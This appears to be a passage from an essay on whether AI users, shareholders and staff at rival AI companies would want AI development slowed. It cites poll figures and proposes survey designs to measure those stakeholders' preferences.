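The companies' customers are part of the rest of society, which Korinek and Balwit's example sets against the companies' stakeholder groups. In Pew's February poll, 49 percent of American adults said they used chatbots. Forty-four percent used ChatGPT, 24 percent used Gemini and 6 percent used Claude. Three in ten adults said chatbots made them more productive, and 5 percent said chatbots made them less productive. Chatbot users gain when companies compete for them by cutting prices or improving their products.

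Customers can still want the industry to slow down. People under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, and the youngest adults are the most pessimistic about AI. Using ChatGPT is consistent with wanting a slowdown, because a student who gives it up loses a useful tool without slowing OpenAI.

Many members of the public are also part-owners of AI companies. More than half of American families own shares, mostly through retirement accounts and funds, and the largest funds hold Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. These savers have little reason to care which AI company wins, but they could lose from a slowdown that lowers the value of the whole industry. For example, if someone has $200,000 in a fund with 30 percent of it in companies that depend on AI spending, a 10 percent fall in the value of those companies would reduce their savings by $6,000. When Gallup asked people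 whether they would keep safety rules at the cost of slower development, it didn't ask them to consider losses to their retirement savings.

Few people seem to think of themselves as both workers and shareholders. In Just Capital's survey, 72 percent of the public said AI benefits shareholders and only 32 percent said it benefits workers, although many respondents must have been both. A poll that asked about retirement savings before asking how fast AI should be developed would show whether reminding people of their investments makes them less cautious.

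### Staff at rival companies

No published survey appears to have asked staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same questions and compared their answers by employer. In their example, Korinek and Balwit suppose that groups tied to rival companies want different things, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. The evidence for it comes from what those people stand to gain and what they have done.

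Existing surveys only partly address this subject. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Similar shares of researchers in industry (43 percent) and universities (47 percent) thought companies should need creators' permission to train models on their work. But the survey did not separate results by company. *Pacing the Frontier* lists each signer's employer, but the signers were self-selected and were not asked who should win.

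A forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposes surveying staff at seven American and Chinese companies. The survey would ask whether they would stop work on more capable models for some months if enough of their peers at every company promised to do the same. The main practical problem, which the post does not solve, is confirming where respondents work without their employers finding out that they took part. A work email address would prove it but could expose them. People on work visas who lost their jobs for joining a stoppage would also have only 60 days to find a new sponsor.

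A survey could test the example directly by asking staff at each company whether their company should slow down alone, whether all companies should slow down together, and which company they would prefer to lead. It would ask the public the same questions. The stake rule predicts that staff would be much less willing to slow down alone than together and would name their employer as the best leader, while most of the public would not mind which company led.

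Staff might also prefer their own employer because they joined the company they trusted most. To separate trust from money, the survey would have to ask how many shares each person holds and compare colleagues within one company. If people with more shares were more eager for their company to win, money would be a likely reason but not a certain one. The people with the most shares usually joined first, and they may have believed in the company more from the start.
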